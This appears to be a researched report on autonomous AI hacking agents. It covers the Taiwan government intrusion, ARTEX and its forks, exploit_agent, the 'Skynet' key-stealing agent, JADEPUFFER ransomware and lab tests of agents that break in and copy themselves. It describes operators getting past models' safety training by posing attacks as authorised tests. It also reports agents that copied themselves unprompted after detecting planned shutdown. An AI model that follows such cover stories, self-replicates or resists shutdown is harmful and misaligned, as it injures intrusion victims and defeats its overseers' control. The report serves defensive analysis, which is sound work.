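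The operator added software that coordinated up to eight agents at once and decided what they should try next. Dream calls the software's method Bayesian, meaning that it estimates each line of attack's chance of working and revises the estimate after every result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 30 percent chance of containing a certain weakness. A test detects the weakness 80 percent of the time when it is there, and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it isn't. If the test finds nothing, the estimate drops to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 9 percent, and the agents are better off trying something else.

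When the agents ran out of promising options, they looked for more. The harness had dedicated research periods, called "Learning Cycles" in its files, when agents searched public databases and security research for techniques that suited the systems they were targeting. One agent followed a link to the public manual for the national login system, downloaded sample code and reviewed it for flaws. None of the flaws it reported led to a confirmed break-in.

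The agents succeeded with fairly ordinary methods, guessing weak passwords and taking advantage of badly configured login systems. Tenable found no single software flaw behind the campaign. It concluded that agents had made attacks faster and able to try more things at once, but had not changed the underlying techniques. Defenders already know how to fix weak passwords, but they now have less time to do it.

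### What people still decided

Liu reports in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* that experts thought the Taiwan campaign was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. Dream, which knows the files best, calls it "near-autonomous". The 2025 group had already used agents against government agencies, so the Taiwan campaign was the first only if the 2025 campaign had too much human supervision to count as fully autonomous.

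Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, told Tenable that people still selected the targets, set the objectives and assembled the harness in the Taiwan campaign. They also reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised security test. The 2025 group had used the same trick ten months earlier, although Tenable describes it as novel. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the software security company Semgrep, also told Blanchard and Satter that there was "still a human in there somewhere."

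The Ministry of Digital Affairs described more human involvement than Dream did. In a statement on 13 August, it confirmed that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies in July and said that they had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. The two accounts may be compatible. Dream had the agents' files, which would not necessarily contain anything a person did from another computer, while the ministry could see activity on the government's networks. A person may also have started each of the 12 waves.

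The ministry didn't confirm Dream's dates or its counts of systems, accounts and records. The ministry said only that the affected agencies had dealt with the attack, and that its cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. If the ministry and Dream describe the same events, as the press coverage assumes, the first alert came 16 days after the last wave.

In the 2025 campaign, arresting the operators would have stopped each attack the next time Claude needed approval. The Taiwan agents could adapt mid-operation without help, so they might have continued for some time without their operator. That makes them closer to a launched agent, although they ran for only four days and nobody knows how long they could have kept going.

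### Who sent the agents

Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry said it had determined the source of the attack but didn't disclose it. Dream didn't name a group either. The evidence for a Chinese operator therefore comes from what Dream found in the archive. The internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data were in the Traditional script that Taiwan uses. The agents also moved from a government website to nuclear safety and then to energy. According to Tenable, this order matches what Chinese intelligence has sought in Taiwan before.

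Dream is the only firm that has published an analysis of the archive. When Tenable wrote its assessment in August 2026, no second company had corroborated a link to a Chinese state body. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters. That is reasonable, because the archive contains a working attack system and possibly officials' personal details, but outsiders can't check Dream's analysis without it.

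Tenable thinks a contractor with ties to the Chinese state, or a "patriotic hacker" acting for the country without orders, most likely ran the operation. It considers a Chinese state agency almost as likely. It also weighed a less likely explanation, a false flag, in which somebody else planted the signs of Chinese involvement.

That ranking seems reasonable, though the evidence for it is thin. An operator who assembles free tools and then leaves the whole workspace where a security firm can find it doesn't look much like a disciplined intelligence service, although intelligence services make mistakes too. The messages are weak evidence against a false flag, since anyone can use a language model to write Simplified Chinese. A better argument is that it is hard to see what anyone would gain by breaking into Taiwanese ministries to frame China, which Taiwan already blames for millions of attacks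 a day.

The distinction between a state agency and a contractor may also matter less than it seems. A contractor could have been following a ministry's orders, or could have stolen the records and then looked for a buyer. The agents' files might look the same in either case.

### A lone operator with the same harness

Two weeks before the Taiwan story broke, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an investigation of a Chinese-speaking hacker who goes by "knaithe" and "KnYuan". The hacker, a self-described security researcher, works from Zhuhai in southern China. Both this hacker and the Taiwan operator used Hermes Agent, but Tenable knows of no connection between them.

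Knaithe connected Hermes Agent to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, from 7 May 2026, and found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent began with a known flaw in a program for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of the program on the internet. Only one was a vulnerable version, and it lacked a setting that the attack required. The agent dropped the program as not worth more effort, compared ten other families of software and picked a more widely used one.

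The second program had about 25,000 installations in China. The agent sampled around 100 and probed roughly 40 of them. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the web forms the agent found required a login. The attack needed a form that anyone could use, which the agent noticed only when it reread the attack code. It scanned more than 50 further systems without finding an open form, and the log ends there.

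None of the agent's attacks succeeded. Knaithe did much better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Knaithe also spent several days attacking a government body in Malaysia. Unit 42 still argues that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes, which seems generous given that the agent probed about 40 machines. Unit 42 argues more convincingly that the agent failed narrowly, because its targets happened to have the right settings, which a careless owner might not have used.

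The case is good evidence that one person can now obtain and run the same kind of harness as an operator who broke into a government. Tenable goes further and treats knaithe's tooling as comparable to the Taiwan operator's, though their results were not comparable. Dream says that making such a system work takes careful adjustment of how the agents coordinate and make decisions, and knaithe's system may have lacked this. That work isn't a lasting obstacle, though, because once someone has done it, others can copy the files. Dream found the Taiwan operator's files in an online archive, where others may have found them too.

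It isn't clear what knaithe wanted. Unit 42 calls the hacking opportunistic, and the agent spent its time attacking systems inside China, which someone working for the Chinese government would have little reason to do.

Unit 42 learned all this because the agent made a mistake. Knaithe had told it to start a file server, a program that makes files available over the internet. The agent started one in knaithe's home directory, which exposed the attack programs, target lists, access keys and the agent's own logs. Knaithe was otherwise careful and had routinely emptied folders after using them.

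### Where someone could have stopped them

Anthropic could close the 2025 group's accounts because every request went through its machines. Nobody has that power over Hermes Agent or OpenClaw. Both are free to download under permissive licences and run on the user's own computer, so their developers cannot recall them, just as a model's maker cannot recall published weights.

But a harness needs a model, and a provider may still control access to the model. Knaithe used DeepSeek's own paid service, so DeepSeek could have closed the account, though Unit 42 doesn't report that it did. OpenAI's models refused some of the requests that broke its rules. After repeated attempts, and before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the same campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably drove knaithe to the most permissive model available. A strict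 provider can therefore push an attacker towards a laxer one, and stops the attacker only if that provider's model isn't good enough.

Less is public about the models used in Taiwan, which CyberScoop describes as open-source but does not name. They evidently still had some of their safety training, or nobody would have needed to tell them that the attack was an authorised test, but that cover story was enough to get past it. If the operator ran the models on private machines, there was no provider to watch for suspicious behaviour, as there had been in 2025, or to intervene.

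The targets' own defences made much of the difference in these cases. A login requirement stopped knaithe's agent, and weak passwords let the Taiwan agents in. The Taiwanese ministry said agents can also use secondary systems, such as backup and test machines, as stepping stones. On 31 August the Taiwanese university STUST reposted a government alert, *In response to emerging AI cybersecurity threats and cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which gave agencies one month to shut down systems they no longer needed and take test and backup machines off the public internet. They also had to isolate old equipment that could no longer receive security updates, or schedule its replacement. The alert doesn't mention the July attack, but following it would close off the routes the ministry had described. These measures work against any intruder, whichever model or harness they use.

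### Why states and contractors want such agents

Most government hackers seem to use AI in more modest ways. In November 2025 Google said it had seen Russian military hackers use AI to write malicious scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026), which covers state-aligned hacking in the first half of 2026, describes Chinese-aligned groups that used AI to write malware and improve their attack methods. It mentions one case of an agent exploring and moving through a network by itself. Security firms can count only what they detect, so the true number of such cases is probably higher.

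Agents appeal to attackers mostly because skilled hackers are scarce. A specialist quoted in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* argues that the number of skilled people an attacker could assign to a target used to limit sophisticated attacks, and that one operator can now direct the equivalent of a whole team. A state's best hackers can therefore pursue more targets, including minor ones that would never have justified a person's time. Salaries are likely to be a large part of a hacking contractor's costs, and agents let a small firm take on work that once needed a big one.

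Speed also helps attackers. A month before Anthropic's report, Adkins, Evron and Schneier warned in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that agents could hack "at computer speeds and scale". The Taiwan operation completed 12 waves in four days and ended before the first official alert. Espionage benefits from speed more than sabotage might, because a stolen personnel file is still useful after the victim notices the theft and changes the passwords.

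Deniability, a government's ability to plausibly deny responsibility, is harder to document as a motive because a backer who wants it has good reason not to write it down. Agents would make denial easier because investigators often identify hackers by their home-made tools and habits, and agents built from public software have fewer of either. Tenable compared the Taiwan operator with knaithe and with JADEPUFFER, an extortion operation run by an AI agent. It found their capabilities strikingly similar despite no known connection between them, and attributed this to the free tools they relied on. Hiring a contractor puts another layer between the government and the attack, and if knaithe can run such a harness alone, a government can also plausibly blame a hobbyist.

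Agents leave evidence, however, because they work from written instructions and write down what they do. These records help an operator resume an attack or hand it to a colleague, but they are equally useful to an investigator. Dream and Unit 42 each obtained the files of an entire operation because a person or an agent had left them online, and Anthropic had the 2025 group's requests on its own machines. A state that uses agents to hide its part in an attack therefore has to keep others from finding these records.

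## Criminal use of AI attack agents: ARTEX, exploit_agent and Skynet

The operator behind the Taiwan campaign had to build an attack harness out of Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which most people use for everyday tasks. Attackers got an easier option in late July 2026, when a developer published ARTEX, a free harness made for breaking into computer systems, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The developer wrote that it was for authorised security tests, but by August criminals and state hackers were using it too.

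### How ARTEX works and what skill it replaces

The developer, who goes by Autumn-27, released ARTEX as an AI-powered upgrade to ScopeSentry, a Chinese program that maps an organisation's computers and scans them for weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*. The user tells ARTEX which systems to attack, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the software can check. "Planner" and "worker" agents then decide what to try, try it, and adjust to the results. A "reporter" agent writes up what worked and how to repeat it. A company that hires testers needs this write-up to fix its flaws, but an intruder can use it to get back in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, which summarises a Microsoft analysis, adds that users can plug in their own tools.

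Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* describes in detail an alert the FBI issued on 13 November 2026. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user has to connect one. It works with Claude and GPT models, but the alert says that attackers mostly choose Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Those models are capable and fairly cheap, and they show no "observable guardrails" when a request looks like a penetration test. The 2025 espionage group and the Taiwan operator both had to invent a cover story about authorised testing. An ARTEX user may hardly need one, since a testing program's requests presumably look like tests already.

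ARTEX mainly automates the slow middle part of an intrusion, in which an attacker lists a target's systems, tests each for weaknesses and works out how one weakness leads to the next. This work normally takes training and patience. According to the FBI's alert, some ARTEX users went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI also warns that ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services that nobody has switched off.

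The FBI says that people with "minimal technical expertise" can now run complex attacks on several targets at once. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a September 2026 attack that suggests how this might look, although nobody has linked it to ARTEX. On the first day, the intruders typed commands by hand and made spelling mistakes, and security software stopped every program they tried to run. The next day, they submitted long, error-free scripts for almost two hours, some with comments that read like a model's reasoning. Within minutes of switching to these scripts, they were collecting passwords and moving to other machines.

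That is good evidence that AI can help a clumsy attacker succeed, but weaker evidence that a complete beginner could have done the same, because these intruders had already broken into a web server before the AI took over. Many of the known users of ARTEX aren't beginners.

### Who has used ARTEX

The FBI alert lists attacks on finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* notes that the alert names no government as responsible and gives no total number of victims. Security companies and police have identified several separate users. Most of the table comes from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The last row comes from Amazon's findings, as reported in Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll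 a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

| User | Apparent motive | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Probably espionage | Customers of the software company ConnectWise | At least 162 customer environments compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese group | Espionage | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Money | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people stolen |
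| A South Korean gang | Probably money | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |
| Several groups with apparent links to China | Free use of AI models, and getting past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges | Hundreds of systems | Number breached unknown |

Some of these figures are disputed. Infosecurity Magazine says the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers' environments. The FBI, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), refers only to "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to log in. The security firm Huntress confirmed 162 successes, or about 7 percent of the attempts. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives about 140 breached targets in 11 days instead of nine. Both numbers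 supposedly come from the security firm CrowdStrike, and the larger one may include systems that the group attacked but did not breach.

If the lower figures are right, most attempts fail, as they did in the 2025 Claude Code campaign.

The attacker on the Korean banks seems to have worked alone. CrowdStrike thinks the suspect is probably a 26-year-old in China who combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026). Microsoft has also seen six Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Salt Typhoon had already broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, long before ARTEX existed. Salt Typhoon doesn't need a free tool to get in, so it presumably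 uses ARTEX to save time and stay anonymous.

### The developer's attempt to withdraw it

Autumn-27 denied any part in the attacks, took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October and said there would be no further public versions or support. This had little effect because other people had already made forks (modified copies developed separately) and went on updating them. By 24 November the security company Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants. Attackers have used one of them, AntiFox, against companies' Amazon cloud accounts. A Chinese security company, ThreatBook, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling access to a "Pro" version. Microsoft doesn't link ThreatBook to any attack.

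The FBI alert cites more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that anyone could reach over the internet in early November, and the FBI assumes that many more sit behind firewalls. Some of the owners are probably legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines in a similar count, and about a tenth of them also ran another tool common in cyberattacks. The rest could belong to attackers or testers.

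Withdrawing ARTEX on its first day might have worked. After two months it was about as useful as withdrawing published weights.

### exploit_agent and newly fixed flaws

Google's threat researchers found a more specialised tool, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The 16 November issue of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes it.

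The tool exploits an old problem with security updates. When a software maker publishes a fix, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the changed lines tend to show where the flaw is, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. Every website that hasn't yet installed the update still has the flaw. Comparing versions used to be slow, skilled work, which gave site owners some time to install the update.

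exploit_agent did this work continuously for popular web applications. Several AI models, some belonging to commercial providers and some running on local machines, compared the code before and after a fix, looked for the flaw and drafted an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw to break in. The software then ran the exploit without asking anyone. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the use of flaws with no human involved. People still had a part before those stages, since somebody set up the server and connected the models.

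The server also contained data stolen from victims, alongside scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords, installing back doors and removing those left by rival criminals, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The operator seems to have been most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. One file had comments in Russian, one of which described the tool as a "pilot".

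The published evidence doesn't show whether exploit_agent itself worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google doesn't say how many organisations were affected or who the operator was, and doesn't connect the stolen data to any particular exploit from the tool. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, went further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, saying that the automated process ran all the way to unauthorised access. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, spoke only of an "attempted break-in". Costello's wording fits the evidence better. The operator clearly stole data from somebody, but could have done so with the other scripts or with stolen passwords. The Russian comments are reasonable evidence of the operator's language, but weak evidence about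 whether a government was involved.

Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online. Defenders had to check them anyway. But an attacker whose software tries each draft on real websites quickly finds out which ones work, and loses little when the others fail.

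A campaign in August 2026 is better evidence that fast exploitation can succeed. Attackers hit hundreds of organisations through two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, four days after the flaws were disclosed, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. They probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to draw up the list of targets. In at least one case, they went from initial access to control of the whole network in minutes. It isn't clear how much of this a person directed.

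Google's view of the danger changed quickly. In March 2026 its incident-response company, Mandiant, didn't consider 2025 a year in which AI had directly caused breaches. In May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit (one for a flaw with no fix yet) that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. Google thinks it may have prevented the exploit's use by finding it first. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the company described the more advanced attackers in September as only beginning to move from prompts to agents. Two months later it announced its findings under the title *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Google sells security products, so it has an interest in a dramatic title, but the cases that other companies found in the same months also suggest a shift toward autonomous attacks.

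### Speed at the price of noise

Google says tools such as ARTEX currently "trade stealth for velocity". Agents send bursts of varied requests, retry immediately when something fails, and move from one stage of an attack to the next faster than a person could. This makes them easier to detect than a careful human intruder, who might spend weeks inside a network doing little that looks odd. In one run against Microsoft 365 accounts, Storm-0940 caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, which any company that checks its sign-in records would notice.

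An agent's noise helps defenders only if someone notices it in time, however. Microsoft describes another case in which an agent took five minutes to get from searching GitHub for carelessly published passwords to taking data out of a company's cloud vault, which stores its most sensitive keys. An employee who reads the alert an hour later can't stop the theft. Noise helps defenders most when software can block an account automatically, though it may also lock out real staff.

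Attack agents probably won't stay this noisy either. ARTEX doesn't try to hide its activity by default, but an operator could make agents less noisy by telling them to work more slowly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report and expects them to become stealthier.

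### Skynet and the use of other people's models

In the summer of 2026, a Symantec decoy captured the instructions of an AI attack agent whose operators wanted money. They called one of its settings "Skynet" mode, after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

In Skynet mode the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. It was to use about 74 tools, defined in its instructions, to search the internet for vulnerable systems, break in, copy databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, programs that use a machine's processor to earn digital money for whoever controls them. It was then to reinfect the same machines, presumably in case their owners had cleaned them. The instructions also presented password theft as ordinary programming to try to get around the safety training of commercial models.

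Skynet has two kinds of victim. Owners of openly accessible AI models pay for the agent's reasoning, and owners of the machines it breaks into lose data or processor time. Unlike the laboratory worms that run on victims' GPUs, Skynet doesn't copy itself from victim to victim, because the harness stays with the operators. A day after the first request, the decoy received a second one from a different address, containing a mining program apparently meant for servers that handle smart cameras. These servers tend to have little processing power, so the operators would need many of them to earn much.

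Nobody outside the operation knows how many machines Skynet infected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that Symantec's decoy recorded the requests but didn't carry them out, so the researchers saw what the agent was supposed to do but not whether it succeeded. The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but this total doesn't measure the size of the operation, because most of the requests came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* confirms that Symantec gave no number of successful compromises, and iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* adds that the researchers had no evidence that the agent had been used in large real attacks.

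Symantec inferred from Skynet's instructions that it was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next", but Amazon later caught ARTEX agents doing something very similar. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, the agents searched the open internet for AI applications and extracted their keys to paid models. They tested the keys and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to run the models that looked for more keys. The operators had told the agents to leave out government websites and targets in mainland China, probably to avoid police attention. Amazon learned this because the agents sent requests containing their own records to its decoy AI services.

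Such a scheme can sustain itself only if each stolen key leads, on average, to the theft of at least one more. If a key allows *n* attempts before its owner cancels it, and each attempt has a chance *s* of producing another working key, then each key yields *ns* new ones on average. Amazon hasn't published real figures, but as an invented example, suppose a key lasts for 2,000 attempts and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Then *ns* is 2 and the pool of keys grows. If owners notice the theft four times as fast, a key lasts for only 500 attempts, *ns* falls to 0.5, and the operators soon have to pay for their own models. Protecting the applications better would have the same effect by lowering *s*. The campaign ran for a month, which suggests that *ns* was at least close to 1, unless the operators were adding keys from elsewhere.

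### The market for stolen access

Security firms call this kind of theft "LLMjacking", after the large language models involved. A thief can use the access or sell it. Early in 2026, researchers at SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for operating AI models on one's own hardware, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Ollama doesn't require a password unless the server's owner sets one up. About half of the servers let their models take actions as well as produce text, which an agent must be able to do.

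Another security firm, Zenity Labs, watched three operators take over exposed servers between March and May 2026. One operator loaded an attack harness and directed it at an operating French auction site.

Criminals get access to the leading commercial models through stolen keys, and sometimes by other means, such as free trials. Google's May report describes services that automatically register one account after another to exploit these trials. Underground shops, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", then resell the access. One of them, Jet Night, charges a monthly subscription, while others charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. TechRadar gives a range of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, and reports that one shop, APIMart, added a fivefold surcharge when a prompt exceeded 100,000 tokens. The surcharge would mostly affect people who run agents, because an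 agent usually sends the model a long record of its earlier work with each new request. In January 2026 the security firm Pillar Security found a seller, "Hecker", offering access to more than 30 providers far below their normal prices, payable in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

The owners of the stolen accounts pay the full price. In several cases that Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst case they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In another case, a network of hijacked machines made millions of requests in about 24 hours before the victim cancelled the key. The thieves sell the access at a steep discount, so they earn much less than their victims lose, but they profit at nearly any price because they paid nothing for it.

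Stolen access also makes an attacker harder to identify and cut off, which may matter more to them than the discount. A provider that notices an attack will see the name of an innocent customer. If it closes the account, the customer loses service and the attacker moves on to the next key. This weakens the main power that providers have over hostile agents. A spending limit on each key would help, because it works even if the owner doesn't recognise the attack.

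### JADEPUFFER

Criminals can also use agents to make money through extortion. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an operation it named JADEPUFFER as the first documented ransomware attack run by a language model. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that a person set up the infrastructure, chose the victim and supplied the first passwords. The agent exploited an old flaw in a program for building AI applications, collected more passwords, moved through the network and encrypted a working database. When one login failed, it produced a fix in 31 seconds.

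The attack made little sense as extortion. The Bitcoin address in the agent's ransom note seems to be an example from online tutorials, so the model may have produced it from memory. If the address was a mistake, the attacker couldn't have collected a ransom. The encryption key was random, and the victim couldn't have recovered the database even by paying. Other criminals have a reason to correct such errors, because victims won't pay gangs known for failing to return data.

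### How much of this there is

Most counts measure attempts, or attacks on AI systems, and few measure successful attacks by agents. Amazon's network of decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Attempts on all other technology rose by 80 percent over the same period. Half of all new AI decoys now receive their first attack within 107 minutes, compared with 19.5 hours two years earlier. Ordinary scanning programs could account for much of this activity. Amazon has moderate confidence that one intruder was an autonomous agent, because it carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes without a typing error.

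Investigators' caseloads are better evidence of real break-ins. By November 2026, when Symantec published the retailer's story, it had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, with most of the activity in September. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) of the cloud security company Wiz describe "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" within a few weeks that autumn. Wiz had also linked nine disclosed incidents at AI developer platforms in what it called "Black October". These cases are few compared with millions of attempts, but each is an actual intrusion. The counts also depend on what investigators know to look for, and part of the rise may reflect companies learning to recognise an agent's style.

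On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or resold access. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

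### What slows these attackers

Arrests have worked at least once, against the seven suspects in South Korea. But police can mainly arrest attackers who live within their reach, and many of the other known users of ARTEX seem to be in China. Providers also keep closing accounts. The 832 banned accounts that Anthropic analysed were only some of those it had caught, and it chose them because it knew enough about their methods. A banned attacker can still use stolen keys or switch to a more permissive model.

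The NCSC found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The individual cases support this: Storm-0940 guessed passwords, JADEPUFFER's agent used an old flaw, Skynet's operators looked for models without a password, and exploit_agent targeted flaws that already had a fix. The FBI's advice on ARTEX is equally familiar. The agency recommends that organisations list every system they have on the internet, keep administrators' controls off the open network, give each program only the permissions it needs, limit how many requests a service accepts, and search their own code for exposed passwords.

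Security staff have given this advice for years, but many organisations still don't follow it everywhere. They usually protect their main systems but forget the supplier portal, which ARTEX is good at finding. Organisations also have to act faster than they used to. Installing updates once a month would have seemed reasonably careful a few years ago, but the PaperCut attackers needed only four days.

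## Laboratory tests of AI agents that break into machines and copy themselves

Skynet and the ARTEX agents that stole keys ran on other people's models, so their operators lost access to a model whenever its owner noticed and blocked them. An agent that copied its own weights to each new machine wouldn't have that weakness. Since late 2024, several research groups have built such agents in closed test networks to find out how close criminals and governments are to having one.

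An agent that copies itself without human help has to break into another machine, then install its weights and harness there and get them running. The earliest tests covered only the installation.

### Copying without breaking in

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two agents, one using Meta's Llama and the other Alibaba's Qwen, had copied themselves when told to "replicate yourself". The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had placed self-replication at the highest level in their risk guidelines, and OpenAI and Google had recently said that their own models couldn't do it. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red*, called the task "rather trivial". The agents had to copy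 themselves to another file system in roughly 30 steps, using skills that models were already known to have, such as writing code and operating a command line.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the Fudan team tested 32 models, again with ten trials each, and found that 11 could copy themselves. The smallest of those 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 percent at 14 billion parameters to 70 percent at 123 billion. A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original and answered requests. The team mostly chose open-weight models, because an agent can't take a closed model with it.

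Some agents did more than the researchers expected, shutting down other programs that were in the way and searching the system for anything useful. In a separate experiment, agents working on an unrelated task found signs that people planned to shut them down, and some copied themselves although nobody had asked them to.

All of this happened inside software containers on a physical server. The agents already had access to the "target", so they didn't have to get past any defences. They did have to install software, which system administrators do every day.

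### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

Palisade Research, a security research lab, combined the break-in and the copying in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on one machine and a website with a planted flaw on another. They gave the agent the website's address and a single written instruction to break in and set up a copy, then left it to work.

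The agent first had to find the flaw, use it to obtain a username and password, log in to the machine behind the website and take full control of that machine. The agent then had to find the model's files on its own machine, transfer them to the new one, start the model there and check that it answered. In the tests of open-weight models, the first agent launched a second one to do the copying, so that neither ran out of room for its working notes.

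The researchers planted four common kinds of flaw, one per website. The websites had no other defences, and they stored the machine's login details where an intruder could find them, which real websites rarely do.

The following table gives results for six of the models against the first website. Many runs ended early because the model refused to attack anything, so Air and colleagues left refusals out of their headline figures.

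| Model | Weights it copied | Runs it refused | Working copy, without refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't reach their own weights, which stay on the companies' machines, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate therefore measures its skill at breaking in and installing a model. Air and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they catch up.

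Claude's success rate rose from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* led with that rise, but very little of it came from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29. Because the break-in was too easy to show a difference between the models, the experiment is good evidence that they have become much better at installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine, but weak evidence about how they would do against a well-defended one.

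The Qwen figures probably understate what a determined backer could achieve. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B took full control in 30 of the 47 runs it didn't refuse but produced only nine working copies, with the largest loss when the first agent handed over to the second. According to Air and colleagues, runs that failed after that point usually did so because working memory filled up or a transfer timed out. They used general-purpose harnesses and did no special training, so a backer who worked on the harness for a few weeks might fix many of these failures.

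Leaving out refusals makes sense when measuring what such a backer could do. The Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers described the task, and anyone with the weights can train refusals away. The last column of the table is closer to what a careless backer would get.

### A chain across three continents

A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself, so each copy must be able to make another. In one set of tests, the researchers saved the state of a machine that an agent had just taken over and started the next attack from there. Again excluding refusals, the copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 percent of attempts on a second website and 6 percent on a third.

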